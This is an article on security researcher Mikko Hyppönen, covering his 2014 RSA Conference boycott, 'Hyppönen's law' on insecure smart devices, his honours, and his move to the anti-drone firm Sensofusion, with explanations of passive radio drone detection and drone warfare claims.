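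RSA's chairman, Coviello (2014), said in *RSA Conference Keynote Address* that the company had used the generator for a commercial reason. By then RSA sold its encryption tools mostly to the US government and its suppliers, and the generator helped the tools meet government requirements. He also said that companies should not work with the NSA if they could not tell its defensive side from its spying side. According to Dark Reading's *Security Firms Face Crisis Of Trust* (2014), Hyppönen read parts of the speech and concluded that RSA was saying it had not been complicit, "just incompetent".

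Most speakers attended as planned. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier, a prominent critic of the NSA, explained his decision in the comments under *Co3 Systems at the RSA Conference* (2014). He doubted that RSA would make a list of the 20 worst companies in this respect, and he thought a boycott would hurt the people attending more than the company. He preferred to be there "speaking about the NSA". In Security Boulevard's *Why I am Speaking At RSA 2014* (2014), another speaker respected both choices but wanted to reach the mainstream professionals who came to the event.

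Winkler (2014), in *The RSA Conference boycott is nonsense*, was much harsher. He wrote that the conference's staff had no say in RSA's products, and that the boycotters were ignoring companies that did far more for the intelligence agencies. He suspected many of them of wanting attention, and complained that journalists did not mention that the boycotters were only 12 of 570 speakers. The charge of inconsistency is partly fair, since Hyppönen's letter did not explain why RSA deserved a boycott and other NSA suppliers did not. The charge of seeking attention fits him less well, because after publishing his letter he refused every interview about it until late February.

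The decision meant that he missed speaking at an event with more than 25,000 attendees, but it probably did him little other harm. The organisers had offered him an uncensored open forum on the subject, which he seriously considered but declined. He gave the cancelled talk at TrustyCon, a protest conference in a cinema across the street, where the 400-seat theatre was mostly full, according to SC Media's *TrustyCon*. He said that week that he did not expect to speak at the RSA Conference again "any time soon". He eventually returned and recorded Forcepoint's *Cyber Crime Unicorns, Hypponen's Law and More with Mikko Hypponen* there, in a week when he was also giving a talk.

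Hyppönen also told journalists in San Francisco that F-Secure was lobbying Finnish politicians, its first such effort, to oppose the looser privacy laws that Finland's military intelligence agency and police wanted. Finland still passed new intelligence laws in 2019.

### Hyppönen's law

In December 2016 Hyppönen tweeted, "Hypponen's law: Whenever an appliance is described as being 'smart', it's vulnerable." People usually shorten this to "If it's smart, it's vulnerable". The investment firm Baillie Gifford (2023) traces the law to a remark in a talk, but Hyppönen's paper from four months after the tweet is better evidence of its origin. He wrote the paper with Linus Nyman of the Hanken School of Economics in Helsinki.

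Hyppönen and Nyman (2017), in *The Internet of (Vulnerable) Things*, argue that makers of toothbrushes and washing machines have become software companies without learning how to secure software. Some of their devices are sold with outdated systems, and some cannot be updated. Others use Telnet, an unencrypted way of controlling a machine remotely that the computer industry had largely given up about twenty years earlier. Buyers add to the problem by keeping the factory password, much as they used to leave the clock on a video recorder unset.

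Their main example is Mirai, malware that searched the internet for connected devices and tried common factory passwords on each. In October 2016 its operators used more than 100,000 devices to flood a company that provided internet services for Twitter, Spotify and other sites with traffic, cutting off much of the internet for several hours. Changing a device's password would have protected it. WaterISAC, a security organisation for water utilities, noted when it recommended the law to its members that even a fridge that holds no secrets can be a way into its network.

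Hyppönen and Nyman agree that manufacturers can update devices and governments can regulate them, and most of their advice depends on this. They want automatic updates that the owner can postpone, because drones have fallen out of the sky while updating themselves. They also want devices that don't work until the owner changes the password. But they say that people will never stop finding new vulnerabilities, so an updated device is safe only from the known ones.

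Mirai could find a security camera sold in 2016 with Telnet switched on and a factory password, log in and take it over. The owner could not rely on going unnoticed, since attackers found a device that someone had put online as a test, according to a talk reported by LWN, a Linux news site. If the manufacturer switches Telnet off, makes the owner choose a password and sends updates, Mirai's method fails. The camera probably still has undiscovered flaws, so the law is still true of it, but an attacker has to find one and use it before an update removes it. Once the manufacturer stops sending updates, known flaws remain open for good.

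Hyppönen's law is true of well-made cameras as well as badly made ones, so it is a useful warning but doesn't help anyone choose between them. "Vulnerable" can mean that a device has some flaw, which is true of almost all software, or that an ordinary criminal can take it over today. Mirai is evidence that many devices were vulnerable in the second sense, but it doesn't show that every smart device has to be.

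Hyppönen and Nyman doubted that advice would be enough, because security costs money and buyers rarely ask about it. Kleinhans (2017) came to a similar view of manufacturers' incentives in the think-tank report *Internet of Insecure Things*. Hyppönen and Nyman proposed making manufacturers liable for digital damage, just as the maker of a new washing machine has to pay if it short-circuits and burns down a house. They did not want the law to specify technical details. Schneier, in *Regulation of the Internet of Things*, also thought that governments would have to intervene, because connected computers can now cause physical harm.

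Their forecast of April 2017, that legislation would probably prove necessary, has held up fairly well. California was the first US state to require "reasonable" security in connected devices, and Oregon's legislature was considering a similar bill while Congress made little progress, according to F-Secure's *Securing the IoT security nightmare is a massive opportunity*. Britain banned shared factory passwords on consumer devices in April 2024. Later that year the European Union adopted a product liability directive that covers software and some losses of data, which is close to what the paper proposed. Hyppönen had become gloomier in the meantime. At a press event in Helsinki in 2019 he compared insecure devices to asbestos, which had also seemed a great innovation, as told by Cotton (2019), in *Is IoT the 'asbestos of the future'?*

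The title of his first book in English, *If It's Smart, It's Vulnerable* (2022), is the short form of the law. The book is a translation of one published in Finnish in October 2021. He told Baillie Gifford that he felt a "duty to write" it because he had been in the field longer than almost anyone still active. He could draw on all 6.8 million e-mails he had received since 1994. He also told the firm that smart televisions and fridges were "just the beginning".

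### Honours and advisory posts

In 2010, before Hyppönen gave a TED talk, Virus Bulletin gave him its award for best educator in the anti-malware industry. The Lifeboat Foundation calls this award "Best in Industry", which makes it sound like a prize for technical work. Infosecurity Europe, a London trade show, added him to its Hall of Fame in 2013. CISO MAG, a magazine for security managers, named him Cybersecurity Person of the Year in 2020.

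Two of Hyppönen's better-known honours are places on magazine lists for general readers. PC World ranked him 43rd among the 50 most important people on the web in 2007, and Foreign Policy ranked him 61st among its 100 global thinkers of 2011. These rankings are evidence of how well known he was, but specialists were better able to judge his work.

Hyppönen joined the advisory board of IMPACT, an international partnership against cyber threats, in 2007, along with Yevgeny Kaspersky, founder of a rival anti-virus company. He has also sat on the advisory boards of Europol, the European Union's police agency, and the Monetary Authority of Singapore, according to WithSecure's *Personal bio*.

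## The move to anti-drone work at Sensofusion

On 3 June 2025 Hyppönen announced that he was leaving WithSecure, after 34 years there and at its predecessors, to become chief research officer of Sensofusion. The Helsinki company makes equipment for detecting and stopping drones, which it sells to armed forces and police. Tuomas Rasila founded it in 2016, when by his account there was hardly any market for such equipment. Karlgren reports in *Värderas till 15 miljarder* (2026) that Rasila is still its chief executive and majority owner. SecurityWeek's report on Hyppönen's move, published the day he announced it, did not mention him owning shares in the company.

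He said that cybersecurity would remain part of his work and that he would keep speaking in public and at universities. That August he gave a keynote at Black Hat USA, a large security conference in Las Vegas. Supernova Fest's *Mikko Hyppönen*, a speaker biography with his new title, still introduces him as a cybersecurity expert. But some of his talks are now about drones. In autumn 2026, Virtual Routes' *Fighting Drones* advertised his lecture on detecting and countering them, and on the problem of coordinated swarms.

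### His reasons

In the announcement, Hyppönen called drone defence a fight that "matters now more than ever". He did not mention Russia or Ukraine in the statement as SecurityWeek quoted it, but he had been speaking about Russia for some time. Finland has a land border of about 1,340 kilometres with Russia and joined NATO in April 2023, a year after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Four months later, Hyppönen gave a talk titled "Living Next Door to Russia" at DEF CON, a hacker conference.

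Three days after the announcement, he appeared on a podcast. Security Conversations' episode notes, *Mikko Hypponen talks drone warfare, APT naming schemes* (2025), list life on "NATO's newest frontline" and a Ukrainian drone attack on Russian air bases among the subjects. According to forumNordic's *EU's "Drone Wall" Silent Shields on Northern Frontier*, he has argued that control of the lower airspace, where small drones fly, is becoming more decisive in war than heavy armour.

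His other reason was professional. Hyppönen sees drones as a different kind of computer, and drone defence as an extension of the work he was already doing, according to Tomić's *In the Age of AI, Drones and Ubiquitous Software, Cybersecurity Becomes a Leadership Issue*.

### How Airfence finds a drone

Sensofusion's main product, Airfence, detects drones passively by listening for their radio signals. It transmits nothing itself, so it gives an enemy no signal to trace and does not disturb other radio equipment at an airport or a prison.

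An ordinary drone's controller sends steering commands by radio, and the drone sends back video and data such as its height. Anyone within range who has a suitable antenna can receive these signals. Many drones use frequencies around 2.4 or 5.8 gigahertz, which are also full of Wi-Fi traffic, so the system has to tell a drone from a household router.

It does this by recognising the control protocol, the set of rules the drone and the controller use to communicate. Each protocol leaves a pattern in the signal, such as bursts of a fixed length and characteristic jumps between frequencies. The system compares what it receives with a library of known patterns and can often recognise a protocol without decrypting the messages. Some commercial drones, notably those of the Chinese manufacturer DJI, also transmit information about themselves. Airfence can read the serial numbers of many of these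 drones and their home points, the places they are set to return to.

The next step is to find out where the signal comes from. One common method compares its arrival at two or more antennas. For example, two antennas might stand 6.25 centimetres apart, half the wavelength of a 2.4 gigahertz signal. A signal from straight ahead reaches both at the same time. A signal from 30 degrees to one side travels about 3.1 centimetres, or a quarter of a wavelength, further to the second antenna, and the receiver can measure that difference.

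This gives a direction but no distance. A second sensor some way off gives another direction, and the transmitter is where the two lines cross on the map. The same calculation for the controller's signal gives the pilot's position. Even a two-degree error in direction puts the line off by about 350 metres at 10 kilometres away. The pilot is usually harder to find than the drone, because buildings and trees block signals from the ground.

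The published performance figures are Sensofusion's own. According to a forumNordic article that is promotional in tone, the company gives a range of up to 10 kilometres for one sensor with a clear line of sight, and a price of €160,000 before tax for the sensor, antenna and software. Karlgren gives a range of more than 100 kilometres for drones with strong radio signals. Both ranges could be correct. In open air a signal is a hundred times weaker at ten times the distance, so the longer range requires a much more powerful transmitter on the drone, a more sensitive antenna on the ground, or both. Sensofusion sells a more sensitive antenna, called KELA. But a buyer worried about a small drone with a weak transmitter should assume a range of 10 kilometres or less.

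### How far drones resemble malware

Hyppönen said in the announcement that fighting drones "isn't so different from fighting malware". He said both are cat-and-mouse games in which defenders look for something meant to stay hidden, and attackers study the defenders' methods and adapt.

The comparison works well for the stored signal patterns, which do the same job as virus signatures. A drone analyst can record an unfamiliar control signal, work out what distinguishes it from other radio traffic and add the pattern to the library. Sensofusion sends its customers these updates over the air. Reverse engineering is as useful here as in virus analysis, because drone manufacturers seldom publish their control protocols.

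He is also right that the opponents adapt. Sobig's writers adapted after defenders closed the worm's first download page. In Ukraine, drone operators have responded to radio detection by transmitting less and moving to other frequencies.

Some operators have also stopped using radio, which weakens the comparison with malware. A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass cable as it flies, and the commands and video travel through the cable. Updating the library does not help against such a drone, because the drone transmits no radio signal to compare with the stored patterns. Malware has to be on a computer to do anything there, so the defender has something to examine. Even Brain, which hid itself while it was running, was easy to see when the computer was started from a clean disk.

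A defender needs other equipment to detect silent drones. Sensofusion offers radar and a type of camera that registers changes in brightness and can follow very fast objects. But radar has to transmit, so it gives up the main advantage of passive detection, and hills and trees can block both radar and cameras. In *Droonien havaitseminen ja torjunta*, a bachelor's thesis at the University of Turku, Ollila (2025) concluded that no single technology is a complete solution in every situation and that layered systems are the most effective. Anti-virus companies also combine several methods, but they can add a new one to millions of computers with a software update, while a new radar has to be installed at each site.

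Armed drones also differ from malware in the physical harm they can do. Malware can destroy machinery, as Stuxnet did, but this is rare, and most victims can restore their files if they have backups. An armed drone that gets past defences may kill someone within seconds. Stopping it can be dangerous too, since the drone and its explosives may fall on people below. An interceptor that rams a drone also usually stops only that drone, whereas an anti-virus program can delete a thousand copies of a worm as easily as one.

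The target of a drone also has fewer legal options than the target of malware. A company may delete malware from its own computers without asking anyone, but jamming a drone can disrupt other people's communications, and bringing one down may count as an attack on an aircraft. Destroying an aircraft is a federal crime in the US, for example, and drones count as aircraft. Many countries still have no clear rules on countermeasures outside military areas, forumNordic reports. Sensofusion therefore sells a standard edition of Airfence that only detects drones, and a military edition that also supports jamming and spoofing (deceiving the drone with false signals).

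An airport with the standard edition may know where a drone is but still have to call the police. F-Secure was in much the same position on the day of the Sobig.F deadline.

Drone defenders sometimes have a better chance of finding the attacker than anti-virus analysts do. Hyppönen complained in his first TED talk that few malware investigations get as far as the attacker, but radio detection can sometimes locate a drone's pilot while the drone is still in the air. Police can act on that information at a prison or an airport. Radio detection is less useful against a long-range drone that follows a programmed route and has no pilot nearby.

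### His claims about drone warfare

Tomić quotes Hyppönen as saying that in Ukraine, "Drones are killing more people than all the other weapons combined", and gives no source for the claim. It is plausible for recent fighting, since by early 2025 Ukrainian officials estimated that drones caused around 70 percent of casualties. But that figure includes the wounded as well as the dead, and both armies keep their own losses secret. The claim is probably false for the war as a whole, because artillery caused most of the losses in the first two years.

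He also expects attacks by "hundreds or maybe even thousands" of drones at once. In 2025, Russia was already sending hundreds of long-range drones at Ukraine in a single night.

His forecast about autonomous weapons goes further. The notes of the June 2025 podcast mention a "coming wave of autonomous 'killer robots'", meaning weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian attack he discussed in the same episode, is weak evidence for this because human pilots controlled the drones remotely. Ukraine had smuggled the small drones into Russia in trucks and launched them close to the air bases. Ukraine's security service did say that some drones continued on their own along planned routes after losing the signal.

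Better evidence comes from partly autonomous drones at the front. The pilot chooses a target, and the drone locks on and flies the last stretch by itself, so jamming no longer stops it. Hyppönen told Tomić that warfare of machines against machines was "already happening", which is true of interceptor drones that chase other drones, although people still direct many of them. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at UN talks in Geneva since 2014, and in November 2026 they still disagreed about whether rules for these weapons should be binding.

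If Hyppönen is right about autonomous weapons, passive radio detection will become less useful, because autonomous drones need no control signal from a pilot. They may still transmit video or their position, but their designers can switch that off. Sensofusion nevertheless describes its aim as protecting people from autonomous weapons, according to Inderes' *Sensofusion suunnittelee listautumista* (2026), a video interview with Rasila. The company plans to combine data from several kinds of sensor into one picture of the airspace, and its radar and cameras will matter more as drones transmit less.

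### Sensofusion since he joined

Sensofusion has grown quickly. It raised about €45 million from investors in late 2025, and in spring 2026 it bought Atol Aviation, a Finnish light aircraft manufacturer that operates from a former air force base at Halli. Sensofusion then presented an aerospace unit whose two projects are a surveillance aircraft and a pair of satellites.

The aircraft, Swift, is a version of Atol's Aurora that carries Airfence and can fly with or without a pilot on board. Sensofusion plans to add radar and interceptor drones. Regulators have approved the aircraft's design by granting it a type certificate, so it can fly near airports and towns without the special permission a large drone would need.

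The company says an airborne sensor typically has three to five times the range of one on the ground. It offers no measurements, but the geometry makes a large gain likely. Over flat land, an antenna on a 10-metre mast can receive signals from transmitters at ground level up to about 13 kilometres away before the curve of the Earth blocks them. From an aircraft at 1,000 metres, the limit is about 130 kilometres. The actual gain depends on the strength of the signal.

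The first satellite, Fennec-1, is due to go up on a SpaceX Falcon rocket in autumn 2027. Sensofusion wants to show that the satellite can detect weak signals from the ground. This will be hard because at 500 kilometres, a common height for small satellites, a signal is 2,500 times weaker than at 10 kilometres. Sensofusion plans a second satellite, Fennec-2, as the first step towards a larger group.

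In September 2026 Sensofusion announced plans to list its shares in Helsinki and raise €300 million at a valuation of €1.3 billion. The pension insurer Varma (2026) invested a further €68 million at the listing and said the company was already profitable. By 19 October Sensofusion was among the year's new listings in Helsinki, according to Cedar News' *Pörssiin rynnii enemmän listautujia kuin vuosikausiin* (2026), which cites the newspaper Helsingin Sanomat. In November the telecommunications operator Elisa (2026) announced a joint venture with Sensofusion, Masthead Oy, to build a privately owned drone detection network.

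It is hard to tell how much of this is Hyppönen's work. Rasila speaks for the company on strategy and money, and the product is older than Hyppönen's appointment, since Airfence 5.0 came out in 2017. forumNordic says that he brought "cybersecurity gravitas and global visibility", which describes a spokesman better than an engineer. Sensofusion's release about the aircraft and satellites also names him as the contact. He had already moved toward a spokesman's role in his later years at F-Secure.

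Finnish journalists often ask Hyppönen about drones. In June 2026, Stephen Sutton objected in sUAS News' *Who Speaks for the Finnish Drone Industry?* that people from outside the drone industry dominated the discussion, though he accepted that Hyppönen and two other frequent commentators were experts in their own fields. By then Hyppönen had worked for a year at Sensofusion, which sells defences against drones, so his commercial interest is a stronger reason for caution than his background. Sensofusion gains customers when governments and airports take the threat seriously, and now that it is a listed company, investors also follow what he says. This does not make his warnings wrong. He had a similar interest when he warned about viruses at F-Secure, and he still played down what anti-virus programs could achieve.
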